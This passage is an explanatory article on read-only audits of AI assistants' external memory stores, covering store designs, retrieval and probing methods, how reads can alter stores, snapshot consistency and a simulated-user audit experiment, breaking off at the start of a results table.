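# Read-only audits of an AI assistant's memory store

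## Memory stores and the ways of reading them

Many AI assistants keep a memory store, which is data held outside the language model that persists between conversations and can affect later answers. The store might contain a user's address, a preference for short replies, or every message the user has sent. An audit measures what the store contains and how those contents affect the assistant's answers. A read-only audit does this without changing the store.

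Information that shapes an answer is also held in the model's weights and its context window. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they are normally the same for every user. The context window is the text the model receives for a single response, including instructions, the current conversation and any documents the user has pasted in. That text disappears when the conversation ends unless another part of the software saves it. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the weights parametric memory, the current input contextual memory, and outside stores external memory. It distinguishes them by where the information sits, how long it lasts, and how the system writes and reaches it.

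A store affects an answer only by way of the context window. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, express this in a formula, which in simplified notation reads

$$\text{answer} = f_\theta\big(\text{input} + \text{read}(M, q)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and "input" covers the current message and any other working state. $M$ is the store, and "read" fetches entries from it for a query $q$. The plus sign stands for combining the input with those entries, usually by pasting them into the prompt. The weights $\theta$ do not change. This helps an auditor because most stores are ordinary text that a person can open and search, unlike weights.

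### What a store looks like

Suppose a user called Dana types, "We finally moved, it's 9 Harbour Street in Bristol now." Designs differ in what they keep of this.

The simplest memory stores keep the messages themselves. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) build one in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* from chunks of three conversational turns, with speaker names and timestamps, without any language-model calls. The store keeps everything Dana wrote, but her address remains mixed in with whatever else she was talking about.

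Other designs have a model extract facts. In *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the latest pair of messages with a running summary and some earlier messages, then writes out candidate facts such as "Dana lives at 9 Harbour Street, Bristol." *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores linked notes instead. Each note holds the original content, its time and links to related notes, along with keywords, tags and a description that a model generates. When the system adds a note, it may also rewrite the descriptions, keywords and tags of neighbouring notes, so an old note can change on a day when nobody mentioned its subject.

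Summaries compress a whole session into a paragraph or so. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, warns that repeated compression tends to drop rare but important details. In his example, an instruction never to call a production database directly might survive the first round of summarising but be lost by the third.

Finally, a store can be a folder of plain files. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the company's model, Claude, requests operations such as viewing, creating or editing a file under a directory called /memories, and the developer's application carries them out.

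Consumer products mix these forms. According to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, library files and connected apps, depending on the user's plan and region. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so an auditor checking whether a fact is gone has to look in several places.

### One small store, from writing to reading

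Here is an invented store for Dana, with six entries.

| Entry | Text | Date written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana's home address is 14 Mill Road, Leeds. | 3 March |
| 2 | Dana prefers short answers. | 20 March |
| 3 | Health in Dana's household: penicillin allergy, asthma. | 30 April |
| 4 | Dana is looking for a new job. | 8 May |
| 5 | Dana has moved to 9 Harbour Street, Bristol. | 12 June |
| 6 | Dentist appointment booked for 3 July. | 20 June |

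The write path is the set of steps that turn a conversation into stored entries: selecting, summarising, merging, revising and deleting. Each step can lose or distort information. In March Dana also mentioned that she doesn't eat meat, but the selection step omitted this from the store. Entry 3 merges facts from two conversations, Dana's penicillin allergy and her son Leo's asthma, into a summary that no longer shows who has which condition. Entry 4 is a wrong inference from Dana's request for help with a CV, which was her brother's. Entry 6 came from a message in which the assistant confirmed a booking. According to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, the company's earlier software often ignored such statements by the assistant, while the newer version stores them with the same weight as the user's own.

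Whether a store keeps both of Dana's addresses depends on its design. In the 2025 system of Chhikara and colleagues, the software fetches the stored entries most similar to each new fact, and a model then chooses one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing entry, delete an entry that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. That system would probably have updated or deleted the old address. Mem0's newer algorithm only adds entries. In the guide's example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and the store keeps both cities with some indication of time. Dana's store also only adds entries, so it keeps both the outdated address and the correction.

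Keeping everything means a search can return stale facts, but overwriting can replace the wrong fact. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a small model that replaced a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. The operation was valid and produced no error message.

The read path is the set of steps by which stored entries reach the model when it answers. Suppose Dana asks, "What address should I give the courier?" In many systems the software converts the question and every entry into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For the question's embedding $e_q$ and each entry's embedding $e_i$ it computes the cosine similarity,

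$$s_i = \frac{e_q \cdot e_i}{|e_q|\,|e_i|}$$

and passes only the $k$ highest-scoring entries to the model. This is top-k retrieval. Yuan and colleagues use $k = 5$ as their default, and Xu and colleagues mostly use 10. Mem0's current search also defaults to 10, but it combines similarity of meaning with keyword and entity matches and drops results that score below a threshold.

Entry 1 contains the word "address" and might score 0.71, while entry 5 contains "moved" and might score 0.64 (both scores are invented). With $k = 1$, the model receives only the Leeds entry and will very likely send the parcel there. With $k = 2$, it would receive both entries and could work out from the dates which one is current, provided that the software passes the dates along.

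With a file-based store, Claude instead asks for a directory listing and opens the files that look relevant, so a badly named file could go unread, just as an entry with a low similarity score could.

### Four ways to read it

A probe is a fixed query or inspection that measures what a store holds or does. Four kinds are common, and they require different access.

A full-store read returns every entry. *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an operator that ignores the query: for a store $m$ and query $q$, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{dump}}(m,q) = m$. On Dana's store it returns all six lines, Leeds and Bristol included. The auditor needs access to the underlying files or database, or an interface that lists everything, though listing interfaces can omit some entries. Mem0's listing function requires an API key and returns only the first page of results by default. The directory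 view in Anthropic's specification goes two levels deep and leaves out hidden items, so a developer who has the files is better off reading them directly. An ordinary ChatGPT user can't do a full-store read, because the memory summary in the settings is a high-level view that OpenAI says may omit details. If a second language model does the reading, a large store may not fit into its context window.

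An auditor can use top-$k$ retrieval as a probe by sending a fixed query to the system's own search and inspecting the results before any model writes an answer. This requires access to the search interface or to a log of its results. Ma and colleagues read the same finished store both in full and through top-$k$ search. If a fact is missing from the full store, the write path is at fault. If the fact is in the store but not in the top $k$, the fault is in the search, which is a common outcome in experiments.

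Asking the assistant a question needs the least access, often just a user account, but the result is the hardest to interpret because the answer depends on the store, the search and the model together. Good wording makes the answer easier to interpret. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) describes current-value and previous-value probes, which for Dana would be "Where do I live now?" and "Where did I live before?" An assistant that has lost the old address can pass the first and fail the second.

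The next step is to grade the answers against the ground truth, the known correct content. Counting shared words is a poor way to do this. Chhikara and colleagues point out that "Alice is born in July" shares most of its words with "Alice was born in March" but gets the month wrong. Researchers therefore often use a judge model, a language model that grades answers or classifies entries. Judge models also make errors. Zhang and colleagues list biases towards certain positions and orderings, and towards a model's own output.

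The remaining method compares runs with and without memory. The run without memory, called the no-memory baseline, uses the same model and question but receives nothing from the store. Yuan and colleagues also keep the prompt template constant, and have a judge model sort each pair of answers by whether memory improved the answer, worsened it, left it unchanged, or changed it without affecting its correctness. The auditor must be able to switch off the store without changing anything else. ChatGPT users can approximate this by comparing a temporary chat that uses their memories with an unpersonalized one. But the unpersonalized mode also drops custom instructions and plugins, so a difference between the two chats may not come from the memory store.

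### What an audit can ask

These methods address four different questions: whether the store contains a fact, whether the search returns it, whether it changes the assistant's answer, and where it came from. In Dana's store, still with $k = 1$, almost every entry has a different pattern of answers to these questions.

| Dana asks | In the store? | Returned by search? | Effect on the answer | Origin |
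|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where should the courier go? | Both addresses | Leeds only | Sends the parcel to the wrong city | Dana's messages in March and June |
| Who is allergic to penicillin? | The allergy, without the person | Yes | The model has to guess who | Two conversations, merged |
| What is compound interest? | Her preference for short answers | No | None, though the answer may be short anyway | Dana's message in March |
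| How should I use my free week? | The job search | Yes | Suggests sending out applications | A wrong inference from her brother's CV |
| Any ideas for dinner? | Nothing about meat | No | None, though the recipe may happen to be meatless | No entry to trace |

The dinner question is the most likely to mislead, because a meatless recipe looks like evidence of a stored preference when there is none. Ma and colleagues point out more generally that a correct response can come from the surrounding context or a lucky guess. The penicillin question shows a subtler problem. A search of the whole store for "penicillin" would find a match, but the fact that matters would still be missing.

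When an answer is wrong, researchers can locate the loss by feeding the model better and better material. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) compares accuracy under normal operation ($a_{\text{normal}}$), accuracy when the model receives the exact stored items that contain the answer ($a_{\text{stored}}$), and accuracy when it receives the original event ($a_{\text{raw}}$). The total shortfall then splits into three parts:

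$$1 - a_{\text{normal}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{stored}} - a_{\text{normal}})}_{\text{retrieval}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{raw}} - a_{\text{stored}})}_{\text{store construction}} + \underbrace{(1 - a_{\text{raw}})}_{\text{reader}}$$

If the accuracies were 50, 80 and 95 per cent, for example, retrieval would account for 30 points of the shortfall, store construction for 15, and the model's mistakes for 5. Dana's penicillin question is a failure of store construction, because giving the model the original conversations helps but giving it entry 3 doesn't. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) uses a similar series of tests, which starts by replacing the system's retriever with a perfect one while keeping the store fixed.

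But papers in this literature do not use the labels uniformly. *MemFail* (2026) gives an example of a retrieval failure in which the store had enough information but the search returned only vaguer entries. In the example, a woman called Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown, and the returned entries mentioned "certain visits to places". Yuan and colleagues use the term more broadly to include cases where the stored text never had enough detail, so a "retrieval failure" in their sense does not establish whether the store contained the fact.

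An auditor needs separate evidence to establish where an entry came from. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines provenance as the source, timestamp and transformation that produced a piece of stored state. Some systems expose part of this information. Mem0's *Memory History* endpoint returns the changes to a single entry over time, and ChatGPT may list sources below a response, although OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor. These records would not necessarily reveal that the CV belonged to Dana's brother, so the auditor needs the original conversation to check that.

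### Why the probe should be read-only

A read-only probe leaves the audited store unchanged, including its access metadata (data about use, such as when the system last retrieved an entry or how many times). The search tool in *Uni-Mem* (2026), for example, reads the memory bank without modifying it, and separate tools create, update and delete records. By contrast, Mem0 has an optional setting that ranks recently used entries higher, so one read can affect the next.

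Questioning the assistant carries a greater risk, because the write path may process the questions like any other conversation. Say an auditor asks Dana's assistant, "Is 14 Mill Road still right?", and the assistant agrees. The system might then save a new entry, "Dana confirmed 14 Mill Road", with today's date. In the next probe, the auditor would find new support for the wrong address, created by the audit itself. If the auditor was working in Dana's real account, the entry would remain after the audit and her parcels would go to Leeds. ChatGPT's temporary chats reduce this risk, since they can use existing memories without creating or updating any. But saving such a chat turns it into a regular one, and its contents can then shape later answers.

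## When reading changes the store, and how audits prevent it

"Read-only" can mean two different things. The strict test is the definition used so far: the store and its access metadata are the same before and after the probe. Under the behavioural test, the assistant's later answers have the same distribution as if nobody had run the probe. The behavioural test concerns distributions because a language model can answer the same question differently on repeated runs, so a single changed answer proves little. If $M$ is the store with its metadata, the tests are

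$$\text{strict:}\quad M_{\text{after}} = M_{\text{before}}$$

$$\text{behavioural:}\quad P(\text{answer} \mid q, \text{probe}) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, \text{no probe})\ \text{ for every later question } q$$

The behavioural test compares two possible histories at the same moment, so that the auditor doesn't mistake changes that would have happened anyway for effects of the probe. Some stores, for instance, rank entries lower as they age.

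A probe can fail the strict test and pass the behavioural one. LangChain is a software library for building applications on language models, and one of its search tools ranks entries partly by how recently the system used them. A mirror of its documentation on blob42.xyz gives the score as

$$\text{similarity} + (1 - d)^{h}$$

where $d$ is a decay rate and $h$ is the number of hours since the last access. According to LangChain's *Time-weighted vector store retriever*, setting $d$ to 1 makes the recency part zero for every entry, which leaves similarity to decide the ranking. A search would still update an entry's last-access time, but the new time would have no effect on later rankings.

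An audit can also pass the strict test but fail the behavioural one. Suppose an auditor asks Dana's assistant about Mill Road, and the software queues the conversation for an overnight job that extracts memories. A comparison straight after the chat finds an identical store, but by morning there is a new entry. Or the auditor might use a conversation that Dana later continues. The auditor's question is still in the context window and can influence the next answer she gets without entering the store. Passing the strict test guarantees passing the behavioural one only if the probe can't affect later answers except through the store.

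The strict test takes far less work than the behavioural test, since it only requires comparing data. Suppose a probe raised the share of runs in which the assistant gives the Leeds address from 50 to 60 per cent. An auditor would need nearly 400 runs with the probe and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Those runs would cover only one question, and the behavioural test concerns all of them. In practice it makes sense to check the store directly and then look for other ways the probe could affect behaviour.

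### How a read can write

The simplest way is by updating a timestamp. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town with 25 characters, each controlled by a language model with its own memory store. Each record has a text, a creation time and the time of its most recent access. The software ranks records by

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives a record when creating it (tidying a room gets 2, asking a crush on a date gets 8). Relevance is the record's cosine similarity to the current query. Recency is $0.995^{h}$, where $h$ is the number of hours of game time since the record's last retrieval. The software rescales each part to run from 0 for the lowest record to 1 for the highest, then adds the three.

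Suppose Dana's assistant ranked entries this way, and her old Leeds address had gone unread for 200 hours and her Bristol address for 50. Their recency values would be $0.995^{200} \approx 0.367$ and $0.995^{50} \approx 0.778$. If an auditor then searched for "Leeds" and retrieved only the old address, its recency would rise to 1, above Bristol's.

Whether this changes an answer depends on the rescaled values. Suppose one entry in the store has gone unread for 400 hours (recency 0.135) and the assistant has just read another (recency 1). On the courier question, the similarity scores were 0.71 for Leeds and 0.64 for Bristol. Suppose also that similarity scores across the store range from 0.20 to 0.71, and that both addresses have the same importance, so importance cancels out when we compare them.

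| Entry | Recency, rescaled | Relevance, rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, before the probe | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Bristol, before and after | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1.61 |
| Leeds, after the probe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With $k = 1$, the assistant would have used the Bristol address before the audit and would use the Leeds one afterwards. This reversal doesn't depend on finely chosen numbers, since it happens whenever Leeds's combined score for relevance and importance is between 0.26 below Bristol's and 0.48 above it. A larger $k$ would reduce the damage, because the model would probably receive both addresses. But if the auditor used this search on the entire store, every entry would end up with nearly the same access time, which would erase the information about what Dana had recently needed.

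In *Generative Agents*, the next ordinary retrieval of an entry sets a new access time and wipes out the effect of the probe on that entry. Other designs keep a more lasting trace. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, model forgetting on the curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed for human memory:

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

$R$ is retention, $t$ is the time since the last recall (or since the entry's first mention), and $S$ is the entry's strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to $S$ and resets $t$ to zero, which makes the system less likely to forget the entry.

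An auditor who asks whether the assistant has forgotten an old address helps preserve it if the question triggers a recall. After three units of time without a recall, the entry's retention is $R = e^{-3} \approx 0.050$. If the audit recalls it then, its retention three units later is $e^{-3/2} \approx 0.223$. Without the audit, it would have been $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$, about ninety times lower. Even if Dana later recalls the entry herself, its strength remains one point higher than it would have been without the audit.

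A read can also rearrange the store while leaving every word in place. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*, present a system called REALM that does this on purpose. They take the idea from neuroscience, where recalling a memory can make it temporarily open to change. REALM keeps facts, events and other items as nodes in a graph, joined by links with weights between 0 and 1. After each answer, a model looks over the nodes that the search returned and decides which links to add, strengthen or weaken, giving each decision a confidence $c$. For a link of weight $w$ and a minimum weight $w_{\min}$, the updates are

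$$\text{strengthen: } w \leftarrow w + c(1 - w) \qquad \text{weaken: } w \leftarrow w - c(w - w_{\min})$$

Strengthening a link of weight 0.5 with confidence 0.6 raises its weight to 0.8. When REALM next follows links to find evidence, it bases 40 per cent of the score on link weight and 60 per cent on similarity, so this update adds 0.12 to the score of whatever the link leads to. An auditor who compared only the text of the nodes would miss the change.

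Song and colleagues ran REALM with and without this step to measure the effect. On LoCoMo, a benchmark with many questions about each long conversation, REALM updated the graph after every question, and average accuracy was 75.97 per cent with the updates and 73.96 without. LongMemEval, their other benchmark, has only one question per history, which gives the graph no chance to adapt, so they had models write one to six extra questions and asked REALM those first. Accuracy on the real question was 65.11 per cent with updates and 62.98 without.

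Those extra questions are effectively probes. The gain of about two points probably overstates the effect of an unrelated probe, because the extra questions came from the same session that contained the answer. When the researchers shuffled the order of the LoCoMo questions, accuracy hardly changed. This is reassuring about averages, but an auditor usually cares about particular answers, and some could improve while others got worse.

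Song and colleagues say that, unlike REALM, earlier systems such as MemoryBank update in response to time or new input rather than use. That seems wrong for MemoryBank, because recalling an entry raises its strength.

A probe conversation can also create new entries, like the false confirmation of Dana's old address. In *Generative Agents*, a user can enter the town as a visitor, and the characters will remember what the visitor did. Zhong and colleagues' companion chatbot, built on MemoryBank, logs its dialogues, summarises each day's events and uses a model to infer the user's personality from them. If an auditor spent an afternoon in Dana's account asking about allergies, the system might infer that she was anxious about her health.

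Searching A-MEM, the system of linked notes, directly should be harmless, but asking it a question in a saved conversation could alter several old notes. In the description by Xu and colleagues, each note has a creation time but no access time or retrieval count, and searching writes nothing. Mao and Zhao add that the search doesn't call a language model. When A-MEM saves a note, however, the released code calls a model twice, first to analyse the new content and then to decide on links and on changes to the neighbouring notes. A note's embedding encodes its original content, keywords, tags and description, so rewriting the last three can change where the note ranks once the system recomputes the embedding.

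Some of these effects appear late, so an auditor who compares the store before and immediately after a remark could miss them. The characters in *Generative Agents* periodically draw general conclusions from recent events and store them as new memories. They do this when the importance ratings of the latest events total more than 150, which in practice happened two or three times a day. If a character's total is 146 and an auditor's remark is rated 5, the remark triggers a round of conclusions that would otherwise have come later and drawn on different events.

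### The case for letting reads write

Some researchers think that retrieval should change the store. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat and Mansour, 2026) describes a user who asks every week about the deadline for a website redesign. Because reading the deadline leaves no trace, the system has no sign that it matters. When space runs out, the system evicts the deadline because of its age and keeps a note about lunch preferences, so the assistant can't answer the next time the user asks.

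Their reasoning goes roughly like this. An active store has to stay within some limit, so the system must demote some entries. It should demote those the user needs least. What the user retrieves is good evidence of need, and therefore retrieval should feed back into the store. They make this the last of six conditions for correct memory. Under condition C6, every retrieval of an item updates its salience (a score for how prominent it should be), and repeated retrieval strictly reduces the item's eligibility for demotion. A query $q$ thus produces an output $o$ together with a new state of the store:

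$$\mathcal{R}(M_t, q) \rightarrow o, \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, \varnothing, \mathcal{R}_q)$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is retrieval and $\mathcal{U}$ is the rule that updates the store. The empty set means that no new information came in from outside.

Orogat and Mansour define C6 as requiring the retrieval itself to change the state. It follows, as they claim, that a retrieval operation which only returns data can't satisfy C6, even if other software records the access afterwards. If the system instead logs each access separately and updates salience a little later, a clean-up job might run in between and demote an item that the user had just needed. That gap can be short, though, and a separate log has a large advantage for auditing, because the auditor's own reads can be left out of it. Orogat and Mansour describe their observations as "structural claims, not theorems". Their prototype, MemState,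 increases salience inside the retrieval step, but they don't measure whether this gives users better answers.

Frequency of use is also an imperfect guide to importance. Dana's household might need the penicillin entry only once in ten years. MemState reduces this problem by compressing, hiding and finally archiving unused material, which an explicit lookup can still recover.

When a system that satisfies C6 runs as designed, any probe that uses its search changes the store by altering salience. Reading the database files directly avoids this but doesn't show what the search would return. Switching off the salience updates also protects the store, but then the audit tests a system that no user has. Auditors can avoid both problems by running the system as designed on a disposable copy. The copy needs resetting between questions, because each question changes the store that the next one searches.

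The problem is more serious if several customers share one store. Orogat and Mansour point out that one customer's query can make a topic more salient and so raise its rank in another customer's results, even where access controls protect the content itself. An audit for one customer could then change the results of customers it doesn't involve.

### Freezing, copying and replaying

Besides copying the store, an auditor could freeze the original or rebuild it from the conversations.

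Freezing means disabling whatever writes to the store and then probing the original. Sometimes a single setting can prevent many of the writes. A-MEM, for example, has a threshold that controls when it revises old notes. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) keeps the default of 100, while *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) raises it to 100,000 so that revision never happens, because not all models reliably produce the output format that the revision step requires. That change wasn't made for auditing, but it would also stop a probe from rewriting old notes. A-MEM would still add new ones, though. A proper freeze requires a complete list of the ways the system writes, and it is easy to miss one. During the freeze, the assistant also can't save anything Dana tells it.

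Copying lets the system run with all its usual writes, but the auditor has to make sure that those writes, and the clean-up afterwards, reach only the copy. *Fortunate Recall* reports that A-MEM's command for resetting its database destroys every collection open in the same process, which forced the researchers to load their simulated users one at a time. An auditor who opened the original and the copy in one process, and then reset the copy, would delete the user's original memories too. The copy should therefore run in a separate process with no connection to the original. It also duplicates personal data, so it needs the same protection as the original for as long as it exists.

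The time of the audit can also affect the ranking. Suppose the auditor copies the store today and probes the copy three weeks (about 500 hours) later. Under the formula in *Generative Agents*, the delay makes no difference to the ranking, because every recency value shrinks by the same factor and the rescaling cancels it out. LangChain's search tool does not rescale. With a decay rate of 0.005, Dana's Bristol address would score $0.64 + 0.778 = 1.42$ today, ahead of Leeds at $0.71 + 0.367 = 1.08$. Three weeks later, the recency parts have shrunk to 0.06 and 0.03, and Leeds ranks first by 0.74 to 0.70, even though the copy's contents have not changed. The auditor should therefore set the copy's clock to the moment of copying.

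Replaying the history means feeding the original conversations through the write path again to build a new store. An auditor may want to do this when they have the conversations but no access to the store. The new store should match the original if the software merely cuts messages into chunks, but it may not if a language model writes the entries. In A-MEM, the notes a model has already written influence how it links and revises the next ones, so an early difference can spread. In Dana's case, a second run might well omit the false entry about a job search. Even if a model had a 99 per cent chance of reproducing each entry, independently of the others, a store of 100 entries would match the original only 37 per cent of the time.

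A replay can also differ from the original store because retrievals change what is stored. In REALM, the links depend on the questions people have asked, and in MemoryBank, an entry's strength depends on how often the system has recalled it. Replaying the conversations would lose these effects unless every retrieval were also replayed, in order and with the right times. Repeated replays are a good way to learn how often a write path makes a certain kind of mistake, but the auditor needs a copy of Dana's store to find out what is in it.

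### Copies of a state that never existed

Making a good copy is harder while the system is running. Suppose Dana's assistant overwrites old facts and stores her home city and her dentist's city in separate records. Just as an auditor starts copying, she tells the assistant that both cities have changed.

| Time | Home in the store | Dentist in the store | The copying program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:01 | Leeds | Leeds | Copies the home record: Leeds |
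| 12:00:02 | Bristol | Leeds | |
| 12:00:03 | Bristol | Bristol | |
| 12:00:04 | Bristol | Bristol | Copies the dentist record: Bristol |

The copy places Dana's home in Leeds and her dentist in Bristol, a combination the store never contained. Each record matched the original when it was copied, but the auditor would still report a contradiction.

Forensic investigators have the same trouble when they copy the memory of a running computer. Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling (2025), in *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing*, divide storage into regions and treat a snapshot as a list that gives, for each region, the value copied and the time of copying. Atomicity is the extent to which a snapshot is free of signs of activity during the copying. In the ideal case, the program copies all regions at the same instant. Since this usually requires stopping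 the machine, they also define a weaker standard, quasi-instantaneous consistency. A snapshot meets it if there was some instant at which all of its values existed together. In slightly simplified notation, with $s(r)$ for the copied value of region $r$ and $m(r,t)$ for the true value at time $t$,

$$\exists\, t \ \ \forall r:\ s(r) = m(r, t)$$

Dana's copy fails this test because no row of the table has her home in Leeds and her dentist in Bristol. An older standard requires only that a snapshot containing an effect also contain its cause. If the assistant changed the dentist because of the move, the copy fails this standard too, since it includes the change of dentist but not the move. If the two changes were independent, the copy passes, even though the combination never existed. The older standard is therefore too weak for an auditor who wants to report what the store held.

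Integrity concerns a different problem, which is whether the act of measuring has affected the snapshot. The auditor picks a time $\tau$ just before starting, and the snapshot has integrity if every region has the value it had then:

$$\forall r:\ s(r) = m(r, \tau)$$

A copy can be consistent and still fail this integrity test. For example, if opening the audit tool updated an access time before copying began, the copy might show a state that existed but that the audit had already altered. Ottmann and colleagues prove that integrity in this sense implies quasi-instantaneous consistency, so an auditor who secures the state at $\tau$ gets both.

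Pausing the system achieves this, and so does copy-on-write, which stops the software from changing a region until the copying program has saved its old value. In the example, the system would have had to wait at 12:00:03 until the program had copied the old dentist record, and the copy would have shown Leeds for both.

In *As if Time Had Stopped*, Ottmann, Cengiz and colleagues (2023) developed a test for the consistency standard, which the group had first published in 2022. Each time a program changes a region, it increases a shared counter, stores the new number in the region, and adds the current numbers of all regions to a list. A snapshot passes if its set of numbers is on the list. For Dana's two records, the list would be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2), so the faulty copy, which has (0, 2), fails. In their experiments, snapshots of a frozen system always passed, while those of a running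 system usually failed.

The failure rate is presumably much lower for memory stores than for a computer's working memory, which changes constantly, because an assistant might write to its store only a few times a day. The risk is greatest when a background job is rewriting many entries at once, and it is also greater if the text and the search index are in separate files. In a fault that forensic investigators call page smearing, a snapshot contains an index of memory locations whose contents changed before the program could copy them. Similarly, an auditor could copy a search index that points to entries missing from the copied text, and might blame the assistant's search for failing to find them.

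### An audit, step by step

The procedure below is for auditors who can control the software, such as developers or researchers. People who study commercial assistants from the outside generally can't, so they have to query the live system.

1. Pause all writes and background jobs. Let any job that has already started finish, and note which ones are waiting.
2. Copy the text, search index, links and access metadata together, along with the settings and the names of the models in use. Record the time.
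3. Compute a hash of the original and of the copy, and check that they match. A hash is a short string calculated from the data, and with a modern method any change to the data will almost certainly produce a different string. Separate hashes for the text, index and metadata make it easier to locate a difference.
4. Start the copy in its own process, with its clock set to the time of copying, and probe it. Restore it from the saved files before each new question.
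5. Delete the copy, together with any logs or caches that contain the user's data.
6. Hash the original again. If the result matches the first hash, restart the writes and background jobs.

If a probe produced another false confirmation of Dana's old address, only the copy would contain it, and it would disappear at step 5.

Probing can take hours, and it may be unreasonable to suspend someone's assistant for that long. In that case, the auditor can hash the original store a second time right after copying it, then let the assistant resume. If the two hashes match, copying did not change the original. Later hashes will differ once the assistant saves something Dana says, so from then on, protecting the original depends on keeping the copy properly separate.

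A mismatch at step 6 could mean that a probe changed the store, but a forgotten background job could also have changed it. Or the database might have exported the same records in a different order, which sorting the records before hashing rules out.

Matching hashes are also limited because they can't show whether the store changed between the two moments they compare. Ottmann and colleagues give the example of a value that changes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, which someone who inspects it only at the beginning and end would miss. If a probe briefly raised the rank of the Leeds address and the software then restored it, the hashes would match, but Dana could have asked a question in the meantime and received the wrong answer.

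A hash covers only the data that the auditor puts into it. Hashing only the text would miss changes to the links in a REALM store and to the access times in *Generative Agents*. Conversation logs and queues of waiting jobs are often outside the store, and they can produce new entries after the final check. Even if the original and the copy match, they may behave differently, because the answers also depend on the model, the search settings and the clock.

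## Experiments that read the whole store

An auditor can read every entry in Dana's store and still not know what is missing, because nobody has a complete list of the facts about a real user. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem in a user-state audit. They invent users whose facts they know, have an assistant help those users with everyday tasks, and then try to reconstruct the facts from the finished store.

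Three works from 2026 share the name MemAudit, so anyone looking for this one should check the authors. Another, by Bhargava and Barrento (2026), is a benchmark that compares a store with the best one possible within a size limit. The third, by a different team, is a method that ranks stored entries by how likely they are to have caused a harmful action. MemProbe was the first title of the user-state audit and is also the name of the 56-episode test suite in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*.

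### Facts that the tasks never name

The user-state audit has 50 simulated users with 31 hidden facts each, or 1,550 in total. The assistant never sees the lists of facts. For each user, seven facts concern skills, seven concern knowledge, seven concern past episodes, five describe how the user sees themselves, and five describe how they like an assistant to help. For example, one user has practical knowledge of local roads, and another wants firm correction when something is wrong.

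For each fact, a language model writes a task that should lead the user to reveal it. For example, the user who knows the roads asks for help ordering several stops on a drive. The task itself must not give the fact away, because the fact could then end up in the store just because the request was copied there. A second model call therefore tries to guess the fact from only the task and the general category. A request to "keep better track of service calls" would fail this check if the hidden fact were that the user keeps careful records, and an editing step would rewrite it.

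A model that knows the hidden facts then plays the user. It answers in character, complains if the help is too generic, and mentions past events that resemble the current situation. The conversation ends when the simulated user is satisfied or after 25 turns. Each user's store builds up over all 31 tasks, and the next user starts with an empty one.

Ma and colleagues describe the whole process as three steps, each of which can lose information:

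$$u \xrightarrow{\text{expose}} e \xrightarrow{\text{collect}} m \xrightarrow{\text{recover}} \hat{u}$$

$u$ is the set of hidden facts, $e$ is what the user reveals in conversation, $m$ is the finished store, and $\hat{u}$ is the reconstruction. Suppose Dana is one of these users and her vegetarian diet is a hidden fact. That fact is lost at the expose step if she never mentions food, at the collect step if the write path leaves it out, or at the recover step if the reader overlooks the stored entry.

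The researchers ran the same tasks with five memory settings. The baseline had no store, and a second setting kept every conversation turn verbatim. The other three used A-MEM, Mem0 and Mem-T, a system in which a small trained model decides what to store and retrieve.

### From a store to a score

After the last task, a language model acts as the reader. It receives the name of one hidden fact, such as "geographic knowledge", and must describe the user in that respect in at most 15 words or answer "unknown". It does this once after reading the whole store and once after reading only the top five search results for a fixed query, "What best describes the user's geographic knowledge?"

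A judge model compares each description with the hidden fact. It gives 1 for the same meaning, 0.75 if only minor details are missing, 0.5 for a partial match, 0.25 for a weak one, and 0 if the description is wrong or "unknown". The overall score gives the five categories equal weight, although they contain different numbers of facts:

$$B = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5}\left(\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} s_i\right)$$

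where $s_i$ is the grade for fact $i$ and $n_c$ is the number of facts in category $c$. For A-MEM's full stores, the category averages were 0.636 for skills, 0.650 for knowledge, 0.416 for episodes, 0.580 for self-image and 0.773 for assistance preferences, so $B = 0.611$. A plain average over all 31 facts would be 0.603, so the weighting makes little difference.

Any grade below 0.75 counts as a failure, and further model calls classify its cause. They check whether the task could have brought up the fact, and then whether the simulated user revealed enough in that conversation for a good memory system to infer it. If the user did, the case counts as a memory failure. If not, it is classified by whether the assistant never approached the subject or the user withheld information.

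### What the stores contained

The assistant completed about 99.9 per cent of the tasks in every setting, including the one with no store. Only six of 7,750 conversations failed, all because the simulated user was still asking for changes at the 25-turn limit. Each task can be solved without knowing anything from earlier ones, so task success can't show whether an assistant has remembered anything. The reconstruction scores differ much more across settings.

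| Memory setting | Entries per user | Characters per entry | Score, full store | Score, top 5 |
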